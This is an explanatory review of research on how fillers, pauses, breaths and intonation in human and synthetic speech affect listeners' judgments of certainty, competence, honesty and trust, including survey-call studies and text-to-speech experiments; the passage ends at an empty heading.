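# Filler words, hesitations, breathing and intonation in AI voice agents, and their effect on trust

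## What hesitations, breaths and intonation tell a listener

People hesitate, breathe and change pitch as they talk, and listeners use these cues to judge what a speaker knows, feels or intends. Voice agents, AI systems that hold spoken conversations and may act on someone's behalf, now produce many of the same sounds. How these sounds affect trust in a machine depends partly on what they convey in human conversation.

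Suppose a traveller asks two railway clerks when the last train to Leeds leaves. One answers at once, "Ten past eleven." The other takes an audible breath, says "um", pauses for two seconds and gives the same time. Most travellers would think that the first clerk knew the timetable and that the second had to search for the answer and might have it wrong. But the second clerk may be tired, or may be about to add that engineering works have closed the line. Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu (2023), in *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding*, repeat an example in which the hesitation suggests reluctance rather than a lapse of memory: one person asks to borrow a book and the other replies "um ... all right".

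A *vocal cue* is any such feature that a listener may react to. A *disfluency* is a break in the flow of speech, such as a repetition ("ten, ten past eleven"), a false start ("it leaves at, well, there are two trains"), or a self-correction ("ten past, sorry, ten to eleven"). The clerk's "um" is a *filled pause*, a hesitation filled with a sound; many researchers call the sound itself a filler. Wehrle, Grice and Vogeley (2023), in *Filled Pauses Produced by Autistic Adults Differ in Prosodic Realisation*, measured 1,027 filled pauses in German conversations and found an average length of 444 milliseconds. They also cite work in several languages showing that speakers usually keep the pitch of filled pauses low and level.

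*Prosody* covers how a person speaks the words: pitch, loudness, pace, emphasis and pausing. If the clerk's pitch rises at the end of "ten past eleven?", the statement starts to sound like a question. A *backchannel* is a short sound or word, such as "mhmm" or "okay", that a listener uses to show attention while someone else is speaking. An audible breath belongs to none of these classes, though it often comes just before speech and so occurs near hesitations.

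### Why people hesitate

Much disfluency comes from trouble in planning what to say. It affects about six in every hundred spoken words, according to the research reviewed in *Disfluency in dialogue* (Finlayson and Corley, 2012), and is more common with unfamiliar topics, at the beginnings of long phrases, and around words that the context makes unlikely. Speakers may also say "um" to keep their turn, because someone else could start talking during a silence. But a filler can also let the listener take over. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) describes the end of an interview in which the applicant says she now has to see "the u:h", and the interviewer finishes the sentence for her. Speakers also have to pause to breathe in, because people talk while breathing out.

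Linguists and psychologists disagree about whether speakers mean anything by "um". Some think it is a by-product of stalled planning, while others think speakers produce it as a signal for the listener's benefit. Clark and Fox Tree, who held the signal view, argued that "uh" and "um" are English words, interjections like "oh" and "well", and that speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" to announce a long one. On their account, listeners infer anything else an "um" conveys, such as doubt or reluctance, by asking why the speaker would announce a delay at that moment.

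Their idea grew out of a 1993 experiment by Smith and Clark. Twenty-five students each answered 40 general-knowledge questions aloud. Every answer was one word, so the students had no sentence to plan. On average, the answer came 8.83 seconds after the question when a student began with "um", 2.65 seconds after it with "uh", and 2.23 seconds after it with no filler. Before they had found the answer, the students apparently had some sense of how long the search would take. A listener could therefore take "um" as good evidence of a long search, but could learn little more from "uh" than from an ordinary silence.

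Clark and Fox Tree drew mainly on 50 British conversations, and most of the speakers did not know they were being recorded. Speakers delayed further after 61% of their "um"s and 29% of their "uh"s. The same difference between the two words appeared in answering machine messages, where nobody can interrupt, so speakers' wish to keep their turn cannot fully explain it.

Critics questioned whether "um" and "uh" signal pauses of different lengths. In 2005, O'Connell and Kowal measured pauses in six interviews with Hillary Clinton and reported that most of the fillers had no silence after them. The linguist Mark Liberman, in *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* (2014), counted some 90,000 fillers in a far larger collection of American telephone calls and found silence after 74% of the "ums" and 49% of the "uhs". When silence did follow, its length was distributed almost identically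 for the two. Clark and Fox Tree, in *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um* (2014), replied that the filler is itself part of the delay, and that a speaker can only estimate how long the rest will last. They also separated silences inside a clause, which disrupt speech, from silences between clauses, which hardly do. Inside clauses, speakers marked 4% of the shortest silences with "um" and 21% of the longest; for "uh" the share rose only from 4% to 10%.

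Counting pauses cannot show what a speaker intends, though. Finlayson and Corley tested this more directly, reasoning that if "um" is a message, people should say it less when nobody is listening. They had students name pictures in a grid, sometimes alone and sometimes with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. The partner affected the students' choice of words. When the partner had used an unusual name for an object, the first group of 20 students used that name 47% of the time, against 11% when they worked alone. But the researchers found no reliable effect of having a listener on disfluency. These students stumbled over 18% of the hard pictures alone and 23% with the partner. In a second group of 24, who saw blurred pictures, the rates were 31% and 35%.

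Van Craeyenest, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2025), in *Do filled pauses serve a ...um... communicative function?*, got a similar result with people describing tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes. Participants used more filled pauses when describing the figures to someone else than to themselves, but only because they used more words; the rate per word did not rise. The researchers acknowledge that the test is not conclusive, since people talking to themselves may still talk as if to an audience.

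The experiments tend to support the symptom view, at least for the ordinary "um" of someone looking for a word. They don't exclude deliberate uses, and Dinkar and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that speakers probably do both. The distinction matters less to listeners, because an "um" is informative on either account, provided that something in the speaker's state causes it. Finlayson and Corley compare disfluency to smoke, which is not a deliberate signal from the fire. People who see smoke still learn something from it.

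### How listeners judge what a speaker knows

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, tested whether listeners pick up this information. In their first experiment, which repeated the Smith and Clark study, people answered general-knowledge questions aloud, rated how strongly they felt that they knew each answer, and then took a test in which they only had to recognise the answers. In the second experiment, other people listened to recordings of these spontaneous replies and rated how well they thought the speaker knew each answer, which Brennan and Williams call the "feeling of another's knowing". Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came after a longer delay or ended on a rising pitch.

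For replies such as "I don't know", delay had the opposite effect. The longer the speaker took to give up, the more listeners thought the speaker knew the answer. A person who says "I don't know" at once probably has no answer to search for, whereas a long search suggests that the person has the answer in memory.

In natural recordings, a slow answer may also differ from a quick one in tone or wording, so in their third experiment Brennan and Williams edited the recordings to set the delay at either one second or five. Listeners rated answers higher after one second than after five, and admissions of ignorance again showed the reverse. Both effects were stronger when a filler replaced silence, with lower ratings for answers and higher ratings for admissions of ignorance. Listeners did not treat "um" and "uh" differently, which casts some doubt on the claim that the two are words with contrasting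 meanings.

An "um" therefore changes what listeners infer about the speaker's thinking, and whether that helps or hurts the speaker depends on what comes next. Barr and Seyfeddinipur (2010), in *The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency*, found similar reasoning when they tracked listeners' mouse movements over a set of pictures. On hearing "um", listeners expected the speaker to mention something new to that speaker, even if they had already seen it themselves. The expectation was weaker when a noise replaced the "um".

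The inference is also hard to override with other signals. PsyPost's *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* describes an experiment in which participants rated an actress as less knowledgeable when she spoke disfluently, regardless of her gestures.

### The same cue from a machine

These sounds are informative when they reflect what is happening in the speaker. The hesitant clerk says "um" because the time of the train is slow to come to mind. A voice agent can produce an identical "um" without any difficulty in finding the answer, because a developer wrote it into the text or because a model trained on recordings of people has learned that one is likely at that point. A listener can learn even less from the agent's breaths, since it has no lungs. Fluency isn't a sign that the agent is right either, because software can deliver a wrong time as smoothly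 as a correct one.

Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mirages* that listeners treat disfluencies as signals whatever the speaker intended, and that engineers have built them into *text-to-speech* systems, which turn written text into synthetic speech. One purpose is to fill time while a system works out its next step. An "um" used this way accurately signals a delay, but the delay doesn't necessarily mean the system is uncertain. Abercrombie and colleagues also see a possible benefit, because hesitation can lower people's confidence in a reply that the system shouldn't state too firmly. Their larger worry is over-reliance. They cite research suggesting that people attribute human qualities to machines mostly without thinking, so a caller who knows the voice is synthetic may still hear an "um" as a sign of thought.

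Listeners can learn to discount a cue, or at least to reinterpret it. Discover Magazine describes an eye-tracking study with two talkers, one of whom hesitated before uncommon words, as is usual, and the other before common ones. After an "um" from the first talker, listeners looked at the picture with the uncommon name, such as an igloo. With the second, they eventually began looking at the common object instead. Learning this took some exposure to a consistent pattern, which a person who speaks to an agent once, for two minutes, will not get.

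An agent's design limits which cues it can produce. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) distinguishes three designs. In the oldest, one component transcribes the caller's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech system voices it. Transcription can lose the caller's tone of voice, and any "um" in the reply has to come from the written text or the voicing software. In a turn-based speech model, a single model takes in and generates audio, so it can handle prosody more directly, but it still waits for the caller to stop. Because it detects the end of a turn by silence, it may cut in when the caller has only paused to think. A *full-duplex model*, the design of ChatGPT's voice since GPT-Live, processes incoming speech while producing its own, and selects many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt. Only this last design is well suited to backchannels such as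 "mhmm", because they have to arrive while the other person is still talking.

The effect of a vocal cue on "trust" depends on what the researcher measured. Suppose a caller asks a voice agent when the last train home leaves. *Perceived trustworthiness* is the caller's judgement of how honest, competent or dependable the agent seems, such as a rating of six out of seven for competence. *Trust* is the caller's willingness to depend on the agent when a mistake would have serious consequences, here a night in the wrong city. *Reliance* is using the answer, for instance by staying out until eleven without checking the timetable. *Compliance* is doing what the agent asks, such as paying ten pounds to reserve a seat. These measures often differ for the same caller, who may dislike the voice but use the answer because no clerk is on duty, or find the voice charming but refuse to read out a card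 number.

*Calibrated trust* also depends on whether the agent deserves to be trusted. A calibrated caller trusts the agent more when the time it gives is right and less when it is wrong. Adding "um" at random might make callers warier of every answer, including the correct ones, but they would be no better at telling which to check. To help them tell, the agent would have to hesitate mainly before answers that are likely to be wrong.

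## Telephone interviewers who said "um"

On survey calls, interviewers who occasionally said "um" won agreement more often than interviewers who never did, whereas in Brennan and Williams's quiz experiments, hesitation lowered listeners' confidence in an answer. In *Interviewer speech and the success of survey invitations*, Conrad, Broome and colleagues (2013) studied recordings of 1,380 calls in which 100 professional interviewers invited householders to take part in one of five University of Michigan surveys. The householders agreed, refused or put off the decision. These outcomes measure compliance, and nobody asked the householders whether they trusted the interviewer.

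Students of speech pathology transcribed the calls, including every "um" and "uh", and measured pauses and pitch with software. Other students then divided each turn into "moves", such as a greeting or a description of the survey, labelled each move from a list of 61 types and counted its fillers. Five of them coded the same calls separately to check the coding. Their agreement averaged 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.82 when the turns they received were already divided into moves.

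Conrad and colleagues sorted the calls into five groups by how many fillers the interviewer used per 100 words. When the interviewer used none, about 3% of calls ended in agreement. With a few, up to 1.28 per 100 words, the share was about 36%. It then fell steadily as fillers increased, but was still about 12% in the group with the most (3.49 or more per 100 words). These percentages don't show how often such calls normally succeed, because the researchers chose the sample so that every interviewer had at least one success.

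The best filler rate is also uncertain. Conrad and colleagues fitted a curve to the individual calls, with a coefficient of 0.89 for the filler rate and −0.20 for its square. The curve peaks at about 2.2 fillers per 100 words, well above the range of the most successful group.

The researchers' explanation is that fluent interviewers sounded as if they were reading from a script, while those who used a few fillers seemed to be composing the invitation for that householder. Pitch varied most in the calls without fillers, although the researchers had wondered whether fluent interviewers spoke in a monotone. They interpret this variation as a "singsong" delivery that stressed syllables people would not normally emphasise.

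Benkí, Broome and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of speech rate, pitch, and pausing on survey participation decisions*, found a similar preference for moderate speech rates and pausing. Agreement was highest when interviewers spoke at about 3.5 words a second and paused at least once, but no more than about once every two turns. Interviewers' median pitch was lower in successful calls than in refusals. More varied pitch was associated with success for female interviewers but with failure for male interviewers. Benkí and colleagues conclude that householders like a delivery that sounds both spontaneous and competent. But they analysed the same 1,380 calls that produced the finding on fillers, so their results don't independently support it.

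### Why the curve may mislead

The researchers did not assign interviewers a rate of filler words, and the calls differed in many other ways. Survey managers often send their more successful interviewers to households that have already put off several callers, and the researchers knew almost nothing about the householders' attitudes to surveys. Interviewers with a moderate filler rate may also be friendlier or better at answering questions.

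The conversation may also cause the hesitation. An interviewer might say "um" while thinking of a reply to a householder who was already interested enough to ask what the survey is for. Broome's 2012 dissertation on calls from the same collection, *Vocal Characteristics, Speech, and Behavior of Telephone Interviewers*, found that questions about a survey's purpose and length were most common in calls that ended in agreement. Conrad and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether householders responded to the fillers or to the tailored replies that came with them.

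Backchannels such as "uh huh" made up 14% of householders' moves in calls that ended in agreement and 4% in refusals. Much of this difference appeared after householders had shown which way they were leaning, so the backchannels may partly have resulted from the decision rather than caused it. Among householders who said they were willing, backchannels rose from 18% of moves before that statement to 29% after it. Among those who said they weren't interested, the share fell from 9.5% to 4.5%.

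A simpler problem is that the calls differed in length. In the 283 calls for which Broome compared lengths, those ending in agreement lasted 171 seconds on average and refusals lasted 48. Broome had already excluded people who hung up during or just after the interviewer's opening, so the full collection contains even shorter refusals. If an interviewer says "um" about once every 80 words, whoever answers, a call that ends after 25 of the interviewer's words will probably contain no "um" and fall in the group with no fillers. If it does contain one, the rate is 4 per 100 words, which puts the call in the group with the most fillers. A call in which the interviewer says 240 words will contain about three, a rate of 1.25 per 100, which puts it in the most successful group. Short calls, which are mostly refusals, therefore tend to fall in the two extreme groups.

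This could produce part of the curve even if householders ignored fillers. The statistical model adjusted for the survey and for the interviewer's experience and accent, but not for the length of the call, and Conrad and colleagues do not report results for long and short calls separately. The same objection applies to the finding that interviewers did better if they paused at least once, since a longer call gives them more chances to pause.

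Broome's own experiment avoided the problem by using only the interviewer's opening words. Some 3,400 members of an online panel heard clips from the 283 calls and rated the interviewers on twelve traits. The interviewers were all female, and the clips averaged about ten seconds, with the householder's speech removed. How confident, competent or uncertain the interviewer sounded was unrelated to whether the householder had agreed. Only sounding scripted was related, and the difference was small, with an average rating of 3.82 out of six for refusals and 3.72 for agreements. It was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of traits tested.

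Other listeners predicted how likely each call was to succeed. They expected more success from interviewers who sounded confident and competent, but their predictions were unrelated to the outcomes. Survey managers may also have misjudged what helps a call succeed. Of the 44 Broome questioned, 36% said it was extremely important that interviewers speak without "um"s or "uh"s.

How interviewers dealt with householders' questions and objections mattered far more than their openings. Householders agreed in 68% of the calls in which interviewers scored high on responsiveness, and in 11% of the rest. Once Broome took this into account, sounding scripted no longer predicted the outcome. But here too, cause and effect are hard to separate, because a person about to hang up gives the interviewer little chance to respond.

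### When hesitation sounds like lying

In other settings, a single "um" can make people suspicious. Loy, Rohde and Corley (2017) used a treasure game in *Effects of Disfluency in Online Interpretation of Deception*. Participants saw two objects on a screen and heard a recorded speaker say that one of them hid the treasure ("The treasure is behind the frog"). The researchers warned them that the speaker might be lying and asked them to click on the object they believed hid the treasure. Half of the test sentences contained a disfluency. After those sentences, participants were more likely to choose the object the speaker had not named.

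*The truth about lying* (2015), an earlier summary of the two experiments, reports that the first had 21 participants and put "um" at the start of the sentence, while the second had 22 and put "uh" just before the name of the object. The position made little difference. Participants began looking towards the unnamed object about 400 milliseconds after the speaker began to name the other one, so they became suspicious almost as soon as they understood the sentence. *Contextual Effects on Online Pragmatic Inferences of Deception* (King, Loy and Corley, 2018) describes the usual explanation, which is that people expect lying to take mental effort and effort to disrupt speech.

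The game encourages suspicion, though. *Veritable Untruths*, which replicated the result, notes that participants knew they might be deceived. In a later video version, described in *Interpreting nonverbal cues to deception in real time*, King, Loy and colleagues (2020) told participants that the speakers had lied about half the time. People who answer a survey call may be wary, but they don't usually assume that half of what they hear is false.

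The suspicion also seems to be mistaken. In *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* (Loy, Rohde and Corley, 2018), pairs of people played the game live. Listeners relied mainly on signs of mental difficulty, but these did not match what speakers did when they lied. *Deceptive deception* reports a similar result from a game in which people described pictures. Disfluencies distinguished true statements from false ones no better than chance, yet listeners used them to decide whom to believe.

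Speakers can sound unreliable without any fillers. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, played 880 pairs of invented words to each of 20 French-speaking listeners. Software had randomly altered the pitch, loudness and duration of each word. The listeners chose which word in each pair sounded more certain in one session, and which sounded more dishonest in another, a week apart. The researchers then compared the chosen words with the rejected ones to work out which features had guided the choices, a method called reverse correlation.

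The two tasks gave almost the same pattern. Words sounded both doubtful and dishonest when the pitch rose towards the end, the pace was slower and the syllables began more softly. Average pitch had no reliable effect. Listeners picked the same word as both the more certain and the more honest in 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. That is fairly high, because listeners who heard the same pair twice within one task repeated their choice only 70% of the time for certainty and 66% for honesty.

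Goupil and colleagues then built the patterns into spoken words and tested whether the context changed how people heard them. They told 20 new listeners that the speakers were answering questions of varying difficulty. Seventeen gave the reliable-sounding words significantly higher ratings for certainty, and none did the reverse. Native speakers of English and Spanish who had no exposure to French responded the same way. They told another 20 listeners that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight took the doubtful pattern as a sign of lying, but seven took the confident pattern as one, presumably because a bluffer would try to sound sure. The other five showed no clear preference. Prosody thus conveyed doubt quite consistently, but its effect on perceived honesty depended on what listeners thought the speaker was trying to do.

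### Sounding unscripted and sounding unsure

The results from the survey calls and the treasure game conflict less than they seem to, because the listeners were making different decisions. In the game, they only had to judge whether a sentence was true. Someone answering a survey call has to decide whether to spend time talking to a stranger, and may care more about whether the stranger is reading from a script.

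In a sample transcript from Conrad and colleagues, an interviewer says, "Um, you may have gotten a letter from us." The "um" makes the sentence sound improvised, but it gives the householder little reason to doubt that there was a letter. If the householder asks, "Are you really from the university?" and the interviewer replies, "Um ... yes," the same sound suggests doubt or evasion, because the interviewer ought to know the answer. The number of fillers probably matters too. One or two may sound natural, but a caller who hesitates in every sentence sounds unprepared, which would fit the drop in agreement at the highest filler rates.

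This account is plausible, but the evidence that sounding unscripted helps is weaker than the evidence that sounding unsure hurts. Broome's difference of a tenth of a point is the most direct evidence of a benefit. An older experiment by Christenfeld, which Conrad and colleagues cite, partly conflicts with this. Listeners thought a speaker was more relaxed and more eloquent with fillers than with silent pauses of the same length. But when Christenfeld cut out both the fillers and the pauses, the speaker sounded as relaxed as with fillers, and more eloquent.

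Conrad and colleagues propose a field experiment comparing low, medium and high filler rates. To separate the two impressions, they would also have to vary where the fillers fall. They would need to keep the wording of the opening the same across calls, so that a householder's early refusal could not change the interviewer's filler rate.

### What carries over to a machine

Conrad and colleagues suggest that automated interviewers might speak with moderate disfluency, or adjust their fillers to the person on the line. Their data are too weak to support this, because they do not show that adding "um" to a given voice would raise agreement, even for a human interviewer. The 36% is therefore not a sound target for software.

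The reason for any benefit may also disappear when the caller is software. A human interviewer's "um" suggests that someone is making an effort to speak to this householder in particular, but software can insert the same "um" into a thousand identical calls. A householder who knows this has no reason to feel specially addressed, and one who doesn't may agree because the caller seems to be a person. An experiment on compliance with machines would have to separate these two cases.

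The findings on doubt probably transfer more easily to voice agents. Listeners in Goupil and colleagues' experiments heard doubt in meaningless words when software changed their pitch and pace, although the speakers had no doubts to express. A voice agent could therefore sound unsure of a correct answer if it ends a statement on a rising pitch. But the original recordings were of human voices, and listeners in the later experiments believed they were judging people. A caller who knows the voice is synthetic might hear the rise as doubt or as a software fault.

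## Synthetic voices with adjustable hesitation

A synthetic voice can speak the same sentence with and without an "um", so researchers can separate the effect of hesitation from everything else that varied between the survey calls. Groups at the University of Edinburgh and at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm have done much of this work. In most of their experiments, listeners rated short clips on qualities such as how certain or competent the speaker sounded, but did not have to act on what the voice said.

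### Why early synthetic "um"s failed

Engineers have usually built TTS voices from studio recordings of someone reading prepared sentences. The sentences contain no fillers, so the software has no examples to learn from. Dall, Wester and Corley (2014), in *The Effect of Filled Pauses and Speaking Rate on Speech Comprehension*, found that hesitation in a voice of this kind lacked a benefit it has in human speech.

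One experiment measured how quickly people recognise a word. Thirty listeners saw a word on a screen, then heard a sentence and pressed a button when they heard the word. In some sentences a disfluency came just before the word, and in others the researchers had replaced it with a silent pause of the same length. With recordings of real speech, listeners took 532 milliseconds to respond after a disfluency and 571 after a silent pause, as if the hesitation had alerted them. The advantage remained when the researchers passed the recordings through a vocoder, software that converts speech into numbers and rebuilds it. It disappeared with fully synthetic sentences, where listeners took 555 milliseconds after a disfluency and 540 after a pause, a difference that could easily be chance.

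The synthetic voice also spoke more slowly than the real people, so the researchers matched the speeds in a second experiment with 32 new listeners. Real disfluencies again made recognition faster, by 22 milliseconds, but synthetic ones now made it slower, by 23 milliseconds. The disfluencies included repetitions and, in the first experiment, "oh", so the results can't be attributed to "uh" alone.

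Dall and colleagues blamed the way the software pronounced "uh". Its dictionary listed the sound as a schwa, the weak vowel at the start of "about". In read sentences, that vowel changes with the sounds around it, whereas people hold an "uh" fairly steady. Because the software had only ordinary schwas to copy, it made some fillers very long and others very short.

*Artificial Personality and Disfluency*, by Wester, Aylett and colleagues (2015), tested how fillers affect the personality listeners attribute to a synthetic voice. The Scottish voice was assembled from fragments of a woman's read speech, with fillers spliced in from her spontaneous speech. It delivered 16 short paragraphs, including descriptions of how someone approaches work. The researchers also made fluent versions and versions with fillers from the read recordings. Forty-five listeners answered ten questions about the speaker,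 such as whether this person would prepare for things in advance or insult people. Fillers made the voice seem less conscientious. Depending on the text, they also made it seem less open, or less outgoing and more neurotic, but they had no detectable effect on how agreeable it seemed.

These speakers, though, used one filler per sentence, or nearly seven per 100 words. That is about twice the rate that put a survey call in Conrad and colleagues' most hesitant group. The fillers also included "like", "you know" and "I mean", so listeners may have been reacting to those rather than to "um".

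Training a voice on conversation to improve its fillers can make it less appealing to listeners than a voice trained on reading. People in conversation swallow sounds and repeat themselves, so the audio matches its transcript less closely than read speech does, as Lameris, Mehta and colleagues note in *Prosody-Controllable Spontaneous TTS with Neural HMMs* (2022). In *Synthesising Filled Pauses* (2016), Dall, Tomalin and Wester built one voice from about an hour of a woman's reading and another from about an hour of her conversation. Listeners preferred the voice built from reading in 59.5% of comparisons, even though every test sentence contained a filler.

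The researchers therefore combined the recordings. They gave the vowel in fillers its own symbol, separate from the ordinary vowel's, and labelled each training sentence as read or spontaneous. The software could then produce a sentence in the read style and its "uh" in the spontaneous style. In the conversations they measured, an "uh" typically lasted about 0.39 seconds. With the ordinary vowel symbol and the read style, the synthetic "uh" lasted only 0.06 seconds, which was shorter than the voice's average vowel. The new symbol lengthened it to 0.14 seconds, and adding the spontaneous style brought it to 0.24. Ten listeners preferred speech made with the new symbol in 63% of comparisons with the old one. Switching style for the filler made no further difference to how natural they found the speech.

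### How the Stockholm voices work

A few years later, neural networks had made conversational recordings much easier to use. In *How to train your fillers* (2019), Székely, Henter and colleagues built a voice from nine hours of one man talking on a technology podcast. Software split the recording at his breaths, so each training example contained the words he spoke in one breath. The network trained first on about 24 hours of reading aloud, which reduced mispronunciations, and then on the podcast. The transcripts included every "uh" and "um" as a word, so a user could type "um" anywhere in a sentence and hear it there, or leave it out.

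Other sounds can have labels too. In *Synthesis after a couple PINTs*, Elmers, O'Mahony and Székely (2023) trained a voice on lectures from Yale University, using a comma to mark a silence, a semicolon for an intake of breath and "tk" for a click of the tongue. But the voice produced a click only next to a silence or a breath, and otherwise treated "tk" as text to pronounce.

Pitch and pace need a different method, because they belong to a whole stretch of speech. Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues, in *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, measured the average pitch and the number of syllables per second in each stretch of the training recordings. They gave the network both numbers along with the text, and it learned how the speaker sounded at different values. A user can then change either number without changing the words. The result sounds more natural than a finished recording that has been stretched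 or shifted in pitch, but the control is less precise. If the user sets a higher average pitch, the network may raise the pitch of the whole sentence or only its ending, and a rising ending can suggest doubt on its own.

Székely and colleagues also trained a version of the podcast voice on transcripts with all the fillers left out. The audio still contained them, and the network learned to add its own. It did so in 34% of the test utterances, compared with 51% for the speaker himself. In utterances where he had hesitated, the network added a filler 37% of the time, against 30% elsewhere. It had therefore learned something about which sentences tend to contain an "um", but it had no information about whether a statement was true.

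Listeners found the fillers convincing, at least when they knew to expect them. Forty people compared pairs of synthetic hesitations, and they found neither one realistic in only 7% of comparisons. In other tests with a podcast voice, Székely, Henter and colleagues (2019) found that filled pauses made the speaker seem more authentic. This is the clearest benefit of fillers in the Stockholm work, though a speaker can sound both authentic and unsure.

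### What makes a synthetic speaker sound unsure

In 2022, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues used their controls to compare several signs of uncertainty. Their voice, built from an Irish man's impromptu monologues, spoke eight sentences beginning "I think", such as "I think that's the more accurate version." It spoke each sentence with no filler, with an "uh" at the start, and with an "uh" in the middle. The researchers made each version at three levels of pitch and three of speed, for a total of 216 clips. They analysed the ratings of 34 listeners, who moved a slider between "very hesitant" and "very confident".

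Speakers sounded most confident with no filler and least confident with a filler in the middle of the sentence. Lower pitch and faster speech also made them sound more confident, and the effects were roughly additive. Fillers mattered most, with an F value of 598, compared with 99 for pitch and 52 for speed. The F value compares the differences between conditions with the unexplained variation in the ratings.

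That ranking depends partly on how widely the researchers varied each cue. Average pitch ranged from 107 to 147 hertz, but speed ranged only from 3.2 to 3.8 syllables a second, and a wider range of speeds might have had more effect. The cues also interacted. For instance, the difference between low and medium pitch was significant only in sentences without a filler, perhaps because an "uh" made the subtler cue harder to notice.

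Elmers and colleagues asked 50 British listeners how certain a speaker sounded when giving opinions about works of art. On a scale from one to seven, sentences without an inserted pause averaged 5.90. A long silence reduced the rating to 4.31, and a silence followed by "um" reduced it to 3.72. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the silence, and the filler adds to it. Brennan and Williams had found the same ranking in human answers.

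The researchers expected a tongue click and a breath after the "um" to restore some certainty by suggesting that the speaker had found the right word. The average was 3.51, not significantly different from "um" alone. They did not test a breath by itself, so the result provides little evidence about whether breathing makes a voice sound doubtful. They also did not ask whether a breath made listeners think the speaker was human.

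People expect some hesitation over opinions, but *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults* (Bellinghausen, Schröder and colleagues, 2024) used a factual question and a speaker that was openly a machine. Participants heard a research assistant ask a robot, in German, what it saw in a picture of fruit or vegetables. The robot gave a one-word answer such as "Bananen". The researchers produced the word with a simulation of the human vocal tract, so they could change one cue while keeping the others constant. The robot replied after one second or four, with or without "äh" (the German "uh"), and with a falling or rising pitch.

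On a scale from one (uncertain) to five (certain), answers with none of these cues averaged 4.18. The longer pause reduced the average to 3.21, a strong rise in pitch to 2.73 and "äh" to 2.48. Answers with all three cues averaged 1.59. Most pairs of cues sounded less certain than single cues, but the drop from two cues to three was not statistically significant.

Participants knew the voice was artificial, but they do not seem to have heard the cues merely as software faults, since their separate ratings of naturalness differed much less on average, from 2.95 to 3.41. The four-second pause is harder to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, listeners may have taken it for processing time.

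### Autistic and non-autistic listeners

Half of the 56 participants were autistic. Bellinghausen and colleagues expected the autistic participants to hear less uncertainty in the robot's answers, because earlier research suggests that autistic people have more difficulty inferring feelings and intentions from prosody. The two groups were similar in age and measured intelligence, and scored about equally well on tests of hearing and pitch perception.

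Both groups heard the differences between the robot's answers. Across all the uncertainty cues, the average certainty rating was 2.46 among autistic participants and 2.13 among non-autistic participants. This difference was in the expected direction but was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each person heard each combination of cues only once, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference and does not show that autistic and non-autistic people hear these cues alike. It also included only adults with an IQ above 80.

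Autistic participants took longer to rate the answers that contained cues, averaging 4.3 seconds against 3.4, but this difference was not significant after correction either. Bellinghausen and colleagues suggest that some autistic people work out deliberately what others hear automatically, and point out that most experiments allow time for this. A fast conversation allows less, so if they are right, differences that a rating task would hide could appear on a telephone call.

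### Repetitions, false starts and competence

A speaker may sound unsure of one answer and still seem to know the subject. In *Pardon my disfluency* (2023), Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely studied these broader impressions, using a podcast voice that gave lectures, such as how scientists measure the expansion of the universe, and practical instructions, such as how to build a shelter. Each clip lasted 30 to 40 seconds and had four or eight repetitions. In the clips with eight, the extra four were either a kind common in real speech ("measure the, the echoes") or a less common kind ("in, in this lecture"). Half of the versions also had an "um" between the repeated words.

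Twenty listeners rated speakers on a scale from one to seven. They rated speakers as less confident and less competent with eight repetitions than with four, and the less common kind of repetition lowered ratings more. Adding "um" lowered ratings of the speaker's confidence and of how much listeners would rely on the speaker to teach them something new. It had no significant effect on ratings of general competence, but with so few listeners, that doesn't show "um" to be harmless. Every clip had at least four repetitions, so the experiment found that fillers made halting speech slightly worse and didn't test their effect on fluent speech.

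The researchers had predicted that disfluency would make speakers seem friendlier and more sincere. Neither repetitions nor fillers affected how friendly speakers seemed, and fillers had not affected agreeableness in the Edinburgh research either. Fillers also had no overall effect on how sincere speakers sounded. The findings on repetitions and sincerity are hard to use because the paper contradicts itself. Its results section reports that clips with eight common repetitions sounded the most sincere, but its discussion concludes that more repetitions made speakers sound less sincere.

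A second experiment, with 32 new listeners, added a fluent version and removed the fillers. Half of the listeners heard the clips as they were, and the other half heard the speaker briefly apologise for being anxious. The table gives the average ratings of general competence, out of seven.

| Version of the lecture | No apology | Apology for anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 5.69 | 5.13 |
| Four repetitions | 4.69 | 5.19 |
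| Eight, the extra four common | 4.13 | 4.63 |
| Eight, the extra four less common | 3.38 | 4.81 |

Without the apology, the less common repetitions lowered the speaker's score by 2.3 points. With it, none of the differences in general competence was significant. Kirkland and colleagues infer that listeners discounted the repetitions when they had another explanation for them. The apology probably did not remove the effect entirely. Only 16 people heard it, too few to rule out a smaller effect, and they were still less willing to learn from a speaker with eight common repetitions (4.63) than from a fluent one (5.25). A voice agent could not plausibly blame nerves, but it could say that it was looking something up, a kind of explanation the experiment did not test.

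False starts make a voice sound less competent than some repetitions do. *Evaluating the Impact of Disfluencies on the Perception of Speaker Competence* (Kirkland, Włodarczak and colleagues, 2023) tested four versions of 15 definitions of scientific terms. The voice repeated "the", "is called" or the name in the term, or made a false start ("is known um is called the Boltzmann constant"). Forty listeners, who could play the four versions side by side, rated each for competence from one to five. False starts averaged 2.80, significantly below repetitions of "the" (3.11) and "is called" (3.17). Repeated names averaged 3.03 and did not differ significantly from any of the others.

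The gap between false starts and repetitions is about a third of a point, and listeners who compare versions side by side may notice differences they would miss in ordinary speech. Every version also contained an "um", so the experiment ranks ways of stumbling but doesn't measure how any of them compares with fluent speech.

### From overheard clips to conversation

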